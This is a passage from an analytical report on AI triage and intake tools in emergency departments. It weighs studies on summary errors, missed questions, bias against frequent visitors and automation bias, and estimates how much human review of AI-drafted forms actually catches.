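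Reading the whole conversation may not take long. The simulated triage conversations that Zhu and colleagues built averaged about 17 turns of 15 words each, or roughly 260 words, which most people can read in little more than a minute. Real patients will often use more words, especially if they speak instead of typing, and be harder to follow. Draper and colleagues give "no, no, no, no, yes" as an example of the ambiguous phrasing the scribes had to handle.

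The scribes' performance also depended heavily on the consultation. The median number of errors per note was five for a consultation about a rash and zero for one about a headache. Draper and colleagues suggest that diagnostic certainty may partly explain this, since the clinician was clear about the diagnosis and plan for the headache, while the rash needed further tests. If so, triage is more like the rash consultation, because it happens before anyone has a diagnosis. Longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors, and an 11-minute consultation produced notes about as long as a 5-minute one.

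These were primary care consultations between two people, and the scribe only had to listen. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), an older study in emergency care, used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to condense 100 notes by emergency clinicians from about 800 words each to about 235. Emergency medicine residents found that 47 percent of the summaries omitted something relevant, 42 percent contained something invented, and only a third had no errors.

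The invention rate is partly an artefact of the experiment, because GPT-4 most often invented words to replace those the hospital had removed to protect patients' identities. The errors' potential for harm was also low, averaging 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but that scale measured harm after the patient had gone home. One summary omitted a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose, which could be the most urgent fact on a triage form.

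GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models appear to write much better summaries. Critical care clinicians scored 40 cases for Heerschap and colleagues under a framework called SAFE-Triage, and the language-model tool, which ran on GPT-5.2, averaged 5.93 out of 6 for the completeness of its summaries. However, it was summarising a short interview, which is easier than condensing a long clinical note.

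The clinicians knew which tool they were scoring, and they may have been generous. When GPT-5.2 scored the hybrid tool from the same materials, its average completeness score was 2.28 points lower than theirs. Either the model was too strict or the clinicians missed omissions even with the conversation in front of them.

A tool can also misread a reply before it writes any summary. Liu and colleagues tested how their flowchart tool interpreted 37,200 synthetic patient replies. It confidently misread 1.89 percent of the brief, clear replies and would then have asked the wrong next question. If errors are independent, a patient who gives ten such replies has about a 17 percent chance of at least one misreading. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current tool should do better. Anyone who compares the replies with the entries can find this kind of error, but the form will still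 lack the questions from the correct branch of the flowchart.

### Facts that never entered the conversation

Suppose a nurse now corrects the indigestion form against the transcript, changing the complaint to "tight feeling high up, patient suspects indigestion" and clearing the chest pain field. A good nurse would then go straight to this patient. But if the patient had typed only "indigestion", the transcript would contain no better description to restore, and her jaw pain and breathlessness would be missing from both the form and the transcript.

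Sorin and Klang separate failures to ask from failures to summarise because the two need different corrections. The developer has to fix the summary if it omits a concern the patient stated, but even a perfect summary will lack information the tool never asked for.

The clinicians' scores in SAFE-Triage show how easily a good form can hide that gap:

| What the clinicians scored (out of 6) | Language-model tool | Hybrid tool |
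|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.98 | 4.96 |
| Keeping to the SBAR layout | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| Appropriate triage recommendation | 5.35 | 4.25 |
| Sufficient questions | 5.18 | 4.08 |

Both tools scored lowest on whether they had asked enough questions. The language-model tool's 5.18 is still a good mark, but its simulated patient was easier to interview than most people in an emergency waiting room. The simulated patient gave direct answers with a median length of 13 words and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8 percent of them.

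The clinicians who gave these scores could also read the case record from which the simulated patient took its answers, so they could see what the tool had failed to get from the patient. A nurse reviewing a real form has no such record to check it against. The features the nurse can judge, such as layout and clarity, are the ones on which the tools did best.

Zhu and colleagues gave 11 language models the role of triage nurse and counted how many of the facts a simulated patient could report had come out after ten questions. GPT-5.6 obtained 66.1 percent of the facts, Claude Fable 5 obtained 63.9 percent, and no model exceeded 68 percent. For medical history and home medicines, these two models obtained only 53.7 and 50.6 percent, respectively. The models' scores were nearly equal after six questions and diverged once they had covered the obvious topics.

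Many of the missing facts would not have changed any patient's urgency. The average patient in the benchmark had about seven recorded facts about medicines alone. The share of important facts found is therefore a fairer measure than the share of all facts. In the benchmark's own set of 4,041 conversations, ten rounds brought out 66 percent of all facts but 86 percent of those the researchers had marked as important for triage, which still leaves out about one important fact in seven.

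Choosing the wrong set of questions creates larger gaps. The flowchart tool that Liu and colleagues built chose the correct chart for 85 percent of 2,000 synthetic opening statements, 20 for each chart. The rate ranged from about 80 to 91 percent depending on which language model had written the statements, so a patient's wording can affect which questions follow. In 95 percent of cases, the correct chart was among the three closest matches in an initial search, so at least two-thirds of the wrong choices had the correct chart among those three. A form that listed the other close matches would therefore give a reviewer a useful clue. In the indigestion case, a nurse who saw that the tool had chosen a stomach chart over a chest pain chart would know what to ask next.

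Some facts are missing because the patient leaves them out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public that tested whether a language model helped people choose the right course of action in fictional medical scenarios. According to Sorin and Klang, those who had the model's help chose no better than the control group. Some participants left out relevant information, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what people asked.

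The participants were not patients, and they were seeking advice rather than answering a hospital's questions. An intake tool that asks follow-up questions should recover some of what people omit. But the participants had no pain, fear or embarrassment of their own. Sorin and Klang cite interviews with 40 patients with complex needs and 17 primary care physicians, in which embarrassment was one obstacle to raising a concern.

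A reviewer can recover a few missing facts without seeing the patient because the hospital already has them. In a pilot that Sorin and Klang describe, 31 patients or caregivers in a children's emergency department gave their histories to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Clinicians liked the summaries but noticed missing details about previous visits.

An experienced nurse can also notice that a question is missing, unless the form contains a false "no". Two clinicians did something similar for Heerschap and colleagues when they revised the hybrid tool's output and added questions they thought it should have asked. Some software also tries to detect such gaps. A nurse who notices a gap knows which patient to go to, but the answer still has to come from the patient, and the wording of the question can matter. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians in which fewer concerns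 went unaddressed after physicians began asking whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss.

Triage also depends on physical evidence, such as vital signs, that no conversation would supply. In the comparison of 10,030 hospital records by Heerschap and colleagues, the tools had no vital signs. Of the patients whom nurses had placed at ESI level 1, the language-model tool gave a less urgent level to 67.1 percent and the hybrid tool to 85.1 percent. A reviewer who worked from the resulting form would also lack the vital signs.

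Nearly all of the patients in the 67.1 percent were placed at level 2, where staff should still treat them as high-risk, and only 1.9 percent were off by two or more levels. The hybrid's errors were much more dangerous, because it put 45.1 percent of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower. The study excluded patients who bypassed triage because they needed CPR or similar treatment immediately, so the remaining level 1 patients were less obvious cases, and a form might influence what staff did next for them.

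### Patterns that show up only across many patients

The woman with indigestion has been to the emergency department 14 times in the past year. Suppose the tool ranks frequent visitors below equally ill people who seldom come. A nurse who examines her can raise her from level 4 to level 2, but will not learn why the tool put her at level 4. The tool will rank the next frequent visitor too low as well.

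UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested language models for this problem. They took emergency records from two academic hospitals, one in California and one in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had been similarly ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, all three models picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records, such as a psychiatric history or frequent visits, and checked whether the models' choices changed.

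*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, across the 221,556 comparisons, describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the choice away from the person who later got worse in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. The frequent-visitor description did some harm in every model and dataset. Stigmatising wording caused harmful changes more often than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

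The wording result needs careful interpretation because the paired phrases did not always carry the same information. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A nurse might reasonably treat these two patients differently, but that is no reason to put the second one further back in the queue. The models also compared two patients at a time instead of ordering a full waiting room, and they read records instead of interviewing anyone.

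Harmful details on the form can be accurate. The researchers' example of stigmatising language about frequent visits was "17 visits in the past 12 months", which is a count. A nurse who checked it against the hospital's records would find it correct and leave it on the form. The nurse also cannot see what triage level the tool would have suggested without it.

Other papers report similar problems. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines 32 details about patients, each in a positive and a negative version, and reports discriminatory behaviour in simulated triage. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions. In Jarrett's study, however, adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change. A hospital that tested only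 those details could conclude that its tool was fair and miss the effect of the visit count.

Human triage also has patterns of error. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) describes a study of 78,411 visits to 15 US emergency departments. Among visits with complete data, 8.5 percent involved undertriage. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of undertriage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for non-Hispanic white children, and 1.31 times as high for families who preferred Spanish as for those who preferred English.

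No nurse could have noticed the language difference from individual cases. If 8 percent of English speakers receive too low a level, and the odds are 1.31 times as high for Spanish speakers, then about 10 percent of Spanish speakers do. Among 50 patients from each group, that is four errors for English speakers and five for Spanish speakers. A hospital would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same arithmetic applies to an AI tool, but staff can also run the same form through the tool twice, changing only the patient's language or visit count, which they cannot do with a nurse.

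Error rates can also vary with the patient's complaint. Heerschap and colleagues found that the language-model tool undertriaged 13.1 percent of all cases but 26.3 percent of the 551 with acute neurological complaints, such as a possible stroke. The hybrid undertriaged 29.8 percent of all cases and 58.3 percent of the neurological ones. Their 40 scored cases included few acute neurological presentations, so even reading all 40 conversations carefully would not have revealed the problem. Jarrett found that bias varied by model and wants each tool tested against real patients' outcomes before use.

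### What a clerk and two nurses could find

The table applies these points to the indigestion form. It assumes that each reviewer is competent and attentive, and it does not cover how often reviewers correct the errors they can see.

| Error | Clerk with the form | Nurse with the form only | Nurse with the transcript too | Nurse with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms start after arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
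| 6 out of 10 described as "mild" | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tight feeling" replaced by "indigestion" | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she describes it again |
| "Chest pain: no", never asked | No | No | Yes | Yes, by asking |
| Jaw pain and breathlessness missing | No | Can suspect a gap | Can confirm that nobody asked | Yes, by asking |
| Tool ranks frequent visitors too low | No | No | No | Can correct her level but cannot see the pattern |

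A clerk at the front desk has one advantage over a nurse who reads forms in a back office, because the clerk can see the patient. If the patient is grey and sweating, the clerk may fetch help while the nurse is still looking at a tidy form marked level 4. A hospital that moves its reviewers out of the waiting room to save time loses this advantage.

The transcript greatly helps a nurse who reviews the form without seeing the patient, because it exposes the false denial and the lost description. A nurse who sees the patient can also discover the jaw pain, but only by asking about it. After reading "Chest pain: no" on the form, that nurse may see no need to ask.

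## How often reviewers correct the errors put in front of them

A nurse who skips the question about chest pain because "no" is already filled in on the form is showing automation bias. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends largely on how often this happens. Researchers have measured that share, or something close to it, for AI-drafted messages, diagnostic advice, mammograms and dictated notes. No published study appears to have given triage nurses AI-written forms with planted errors and counted how many they corrected, so any estimate for triage has to be based on other tasks.

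### How automation bias works

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong output, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the output didn't prompt it. In the invented case of the woman whose heart attack felt like indigestion, a nurse would make an error of commission by accepting level 4, or an error of omission by never walking over to her because the tool raised no alert.

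Failing to catch what the AI missed may be the bigger problem in triage, because the most dangerous forms look routine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that the bias towards trusting a machine is strongest when it advises that a case is normal. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes readers of mammograms who took no action when the computer missed an abnormality, and who were reassured by the lack of an alert when an image was ambiguous. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support spent 13 seconds on each examination instead of 21. The share of cancers they flagged fell by 7 percent, although they also raised fewer false alarms. In the large Swedish screening trial, however, radiologists found more cancers with AI support.

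*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. These conditions can all apply at a triage desk at the end of a night shift. How much a tool's reliability matters is less certain. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment in which members of the public predicted the results of speed dates with a computer's help. They agreed with the computer about 75 percent of the time when the researchers put its accuracy at 60 percent, and only slightly more often, about 82 percent of the time, when they put it at 95 percent.

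Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first information one receives. Earlier studies documented it among emergency clinicians, and *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* found it in language models. A nurse who reads the form first could therefore anchor on an AI summary that already gives too much weight to the word "indigestion". How much this harms triage is less clear. In *Clinical decision making cognitive biases and heuristics*, 82 percent of triage nurses showed anchoring, but after adjustment for age, experience and other factors, there was no significant link between the nurses' biases and the accuracy of their triage. The nurses in that study were not reviewing AI output.

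*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that increase automation bias, and adds that hospitals can reduce the bias but cannot reliably remove it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, cite an experiment in which non-clinicians saw a computer's prediction at the start of a task. When the prediction was wrong, those with more time moved further away from it.

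Fluent writing is the most recently suspected reason that reviewers miss errors. Older decision aids showed a score or a mark on an image, whereas a language model writes a summary that reads like a competent colleague's note. NEJM Clinician calls this danger a "fluency trap". The idea is plausible, but as Sánchez notes, nobody has tested it directly. A test would have to present the same wrong entry in polished and clumsy wording and compare how often reviewers caught it.

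Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of software. Researchers have tested whether clinicians act on wrong output from language models and, less directly, whether clinicians notice a missing warning. Researchers do not appear to have varied how often the model makes errors, or how busy the reviewer is, while keeping the cases the same.

### Physicians reviewing drafted replies

The closest experiment to reviewing a triage form comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Many clinics let patients send questions through a website, and AI software drafts a reply for the physician to edit and send. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 such messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, which Medical Economics' *Pros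 and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that took diabetic ketoacidosis in a child for a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one corrected all four drafts.

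Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 95 percent of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 90 percent called them trustworthy and 75 percent called them safe to use. A hospital that asked its staff whether review was working would probably get similarly positive answers, but it would learn little from them about the share of errors reviewers catch.

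Two of the four errors were failures to recognise an emergency, the kind of error a triage reviewer has to catch. The physicians could also read the patient's own message, like a nurse who has the transcript.

The experiment was small, and because it was a simulation, no patient would be harmed if a physician skimmed a draft. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That may be right, but the experiment cannot show it because every participant saw the same proportion of faulty drafts.

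### Physicians trained to question the AI

Hospitals often propose training as the remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

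Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The advice was optional, and about 70 percent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

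| Measure | Sound advice | Faulty advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

Only three of the six cases contained faulty advice, so if these averages cover all six, they understate its effect. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with faulty advice.

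The result should be read more cautiously because the trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group received good AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing that benefit rather than from being misled. The trial does show that a 20-hour course does not make bad advice harmless, but it did not measure how much better or worse the same physicians would have done alone.

The trial also measured the quality of the diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides a closer figure. Physicians whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 64.6 percent of the time.

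The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, compared with the three to five minutes Mao and colleagues give for a triage decision. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves. A newer model would make fewer errors of its own, but nothing in the trial suggests that physicians would spot the remaining ones more easily.

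### Mammograms and the value of experience

The same pattern appeared before clinicians used language models. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale while a supposed AI system suggested ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. According to Sánchez, radiologists in every experience group rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20 percent correctly and very experienced ones about 46 percent. The reading session was simulated, so no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

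Experience helped those radiologists, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a more encouraging result for experts. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and the AI falsely marked some of the scans. Inexperienced readers judged those falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

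The two experiments differ in the direction of the error as well as the task. The aneurysm readers had to reject false alarms. A triage nurse reviewing a form marked level 4 has to notice when the patient is more urgent than the form indicates, and an expert's readiness to dismiss a doubtful alarm does not help with that. A hospital would still do better to assign review to experienced nurses, but it should not assume that their experience is enough to catch these errors.

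### Nurses given wrong advice

The nearest evidence on nurses is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026), a study of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians recruited through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases that came with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

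Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They accepted most of the right ones, so they were not guessing. They also reported trusting the wrong advice less than the right advice, but often accepted it anyway. A nurse who has a vague doubt about a form but files it because nothing specific looks wrong may be doing the same.

The conditions should have encouraged suspicion, because participants learned after each answer whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 accepted it. They then saw repeatedly that the tool was unreliable, but the acceptance rate across all the wrong recommendations was no lower.

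Half of the study's participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no time limit. The two groups accepted wrong advice at almost the same rate, 50.5 and 49.5 percent, but they saw different cases, so a difference in difficulty could be hiding an effect of time pressure.

The study's task differs from triage. Registered nurses do not usually diagnose, and the study did not test whether these nurses could have solved the cases alone. Some may have accepted wrong advice because they did not know the answer, rather than because they failed to check. A triage nurse who assigns urgency every day has more knowledge to help spot errors in a form. The panel company also relied on participants' own reports of their profession.

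Tajima reports another experiment, in which 223 physicians and nurses used an AI recommendation when judging whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct judgment about tenfold, and incorrect ones significantly reduced accuracy. Participants with more work experience were less susceptible to incorrect recommendations.

### The evidence that review works

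The most impressive figure in favour of human review comes from dictated notes. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review makes a meaningful difference, and cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in notes produced by speech recognition. Because they cite it while discussing clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts, a reader could easily conclude that a clinician's check removes nearly nine-tenths of such errors.

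The original study tells a different story. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly change how a reader understood the note. Professional transcriptionists edited each note before the physician saw it, and they did most of the work:

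| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition alone | 63.6% | 468 |
| After a transcriptionist edited the note | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed it | 7.8% | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed a net 427 of 468 significant errors (91 percent), and the physicians then removed 20 of the remaining 41 (49 percent). The physicians had the harder task because the obvious errors were already gone, but they were reviewing their own words and should have known what they had meant to say.

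Some physicians hardly looked at notes before signing them. When transcriptionists cannot make out a passage, they type a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, which an attentive reader could not have missed, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

Zhou and colleagues recorded elapsed time, not time spent working, so how long the reviewing took is unknown. A note typically came back from the transcriptionist about an hour after dictation, and the physician typically signed it about 23 hours later. One note waited 146 days. An emergency department could not hold a triage form for even an hour. The only direct measure of editing time that O'Kane and colleagues report comes from a simulation, in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per AI-drafted note.

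The transcriptionists' success also depended on conditions that a triage reviewer would not have. Editing was their whole job, and the raw notes contained about 38 errors each, which gave them no chance to become complacent. Many errors were easy to spot, such as "cereal" for "serial", although the software sometimes produced a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, as when it turned "disagreed" into "did agree". A language model's mistakes are more often fluent in this way.

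Even people who are looking only for errors miss some. When two of the researchers' annotators marked the same notes independently, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other had found. Most of the missed errors were minor, but the result suggests that no single reader can catch close to 100 percent of errors.

The study supports a narrower claim, that trained people can remove most errors from a document when they have time, a source to check against and no other duties. A hospital would need to create similar conditions to get similar results at triage.

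Other evidence suggests that clinicians do not simply copy what AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information before a consultation. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

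The trial's result is reassuring because it comes from real consultations with an intake tool. But the physicians saw the patients and could ask their own questions, so their task was more like a nurse's fresh assessment than a review of forms. The chatbot's output may also have been good enough that the physicians had no reason to change it, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do with a wrong summary.

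Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians from six health systems a limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, even though only 75 percent of the recommendations were right. A tool can therefore improve decisions even when its users accept some of its errors, which is a serious reason not to judge a triage tool only by the share of its errors that reviewers catch.

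The order of events in that experiment was favourable, however, because the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view and could use it to test their thinking. A nurse who opens a triage form before meeting the patient sees the recommendation first. The information display without recommendations did not significantly improve decisions, so a summary that leaves out the urgency level may not help.

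Clinicians report correcting many errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their notes, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documents, and 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of them. The survey shows that many doctors read the notes, but it cannot measure what share of errors they catch, because doctors cannot report errors they did not notice.

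### How much of the total error review removes

A hospital needs to know what share of all the tool's errors review removes. That share is v × c, where v is the share of errors visible to the reviewer and c is the catch rate, the share of visible errors the reviewer corrects. If the tool makes E errors, the reviewer could see vE of them and corrects vcE, so (1 − vc)E remain.

The experiments give a wide range for c:

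| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of errors corrected or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | AI-drafted replies | About 33% |
| Physicians signing notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Their own dictation, already edited | 49% |
| Mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | Diagnoses and recommendations | 50% |
| Physicians whose own answer was right (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | A language model's answers | 65% |
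| Professional transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Raw speech-recognition notes | 91% |

A result from routine practice with an older technology also falls within this range. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

No comparable measurements exist for v on a triage form, because it depends on the tool and on what the reviewer can see. As an illustration, suppose a department has 200 arrivals a day, and the tool makes an error that could delay an urgent patient on 5 percent of the forms, or ten a day. Suppose a reviewer could discover three of the ten from the form alone and six with the transcript as well, while a nurse who assesses the patient could discover nine. Suppose also that c is one-third for a hurried reader, nine-tenths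 for an exceptionally careful one and one-half for the nurse at the bedside.

| Review | v | c | Share removed (v × c) | Errors corrected per day | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only, hurried | 0.3 | 0.33 | 10% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Form only, careful | 0.3 | 0.90 | 27% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Form and transcript, hurried | 0.6 | 0.33 | 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Form and transcript, careful | 0.6 | 0.90 | 54% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
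| Assessment of the patient | 0.9 | 0.50 | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Even the careful form-only reviewers let 73 percent of all dangerous errors through. Perfect form-only reviewers would do only slightly better, because seven of the ten errors are not on the form. On these assumptions, a nurse who sees the patient and catches half of the errors that can be found removes more errors than a reviewer who catches nearly every error on the form.

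The two quantities multiply, so improving one helps little while the other stays low. Giving the transcript to a hurried reader saves one more patient a day from a wrong form, compared with almost three for a careful reader. The transcript might also lower c, since it gives the reviewer more to read in the same time, and this could cancel part of the gain.

A single value of c hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose a nurse with the transcript corrects two of the three contradictions on the form and one of the three errors that can be found only by checking the transcript. That is three of the six visible errors, so c is one-half, and review removes 30 percent of all ten errors. If the four invisible errors are the missed heart attacks and strokes, review removes none of the errors that matter most. A hospital should therefore calculate v and c separately for the emergencies it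 most fears missing.

Tajima's simulation of AI-assisted nursing similarly multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance that the nurse relies on it. It estimates that an inexperienced nurse on a complex task needs a tool that is right at least 89 percent of the time to keep errors below 10 percent. This threshold is only a rough guide, because Tajima calibrated the model on the public's predictions about speed dates. The main version also assumes that a nurse who does not rely on the AI will get the answer right, which amounts to setting v at 1. That assumption fails when a fact is missing from a triage form, because a nurse can distrust the tool completely and still not know that the patient is breathless.

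Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct forms. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, about 16 percent of responses to correct recommendations counted as rejections, including some that timed out. If nurses in the example wrongly changed 2 percent of the 190 correct forms, they would add nearly four errors a day, more than a form-only reviewer removes. Many of those changes would probably cause overtriage rather than undertriage.

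The values of c may be too high for a real department. In the example, a reviewer who sees only the forms meets a visible dangerous error in about one form in every 67. Errors appeared in more than one draft in five in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and in half of the recommendations in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. If alertness falls as errors become rarer, triage nurses will catch a smaller share than these volunteers did. Having a real patient in the next room may make nurses more careful, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

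## Whether better design makes review catch more

Designers can try to raise either part of v × c, the share of a tool's errors that review removes. A transcript beside the form raises v, the share of errors that the reviewer can see. A warning colour is meant to raise c, the share of visible errors that the reviewer corrects. Other designs reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from physicians diagnosing written or acted cases, so it is more useful for choosing which designs to test in triage than for estimating how much they would help there.

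### A screen with the transcript beside the note

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (July 2025) describe g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or advice. A physician later reviews its work on a screen that shows the transcript, a structured note and a draft message to the patient side by side. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

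Actors played patients in 60 text-chat scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with the history taken once by g-AMIE, once by an early-career physician, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing whether software or a person had interviewed the patient. Other physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

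g-AMIE covered 64.2 percent of the red flags listed for the scenarios, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0 and 51.7 percent. The lists were deliberately broad, and a good clinician would not ask about everything on them. Still, g-AMIE left out more than a third of the listed questions.

The reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of 4 of g-AMIE's 60 notes, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. Edits helped more often when a person had taken the history, improving 12 of the early-career physicians' notes and 10 of the other clinicians' notes.

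The quality of the drafts probably explains much of this. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians, so its reviewers had fewer errors to fix and more correct text that they could make worse. Suppose a draft is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the reviewer, working alone, would be right in 75. A reviewer who always substituted their own answer would lower the accuracy to 75. To improve on the draft, they have to overrule it mainly where it is wrong, which is difficult without information that the draft lacks. The reviewers in this study had only the transcript and the note, and in interviews they asked for more ways to contact the patient, whereas a triage nurse can go and see the patient in person.

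Neglect alone does not explain the result, because reviewers across all three groups saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the sections they read. Some of the edits may also have been more useful than the diagnostic ratings show. Reviewers often added a more urgent level of care, which matters greatly in triage but may not change the diagnosis. They also consistently corrected invented statements, which a transcript beside the note should make possible. Other edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have wanted those reasons.

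g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. Better models will write better drafts, and reviewers who have no new information will find it harder still to improve them.

### Links from each entry to its source

A link from an entry to the patient's reply saves the reviewer from searching the transcript. The closest test of how such links affect people is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026. It tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and displays the passages it relied on. In the trial, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

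The physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and those judgments went along with large differences in what they did next:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

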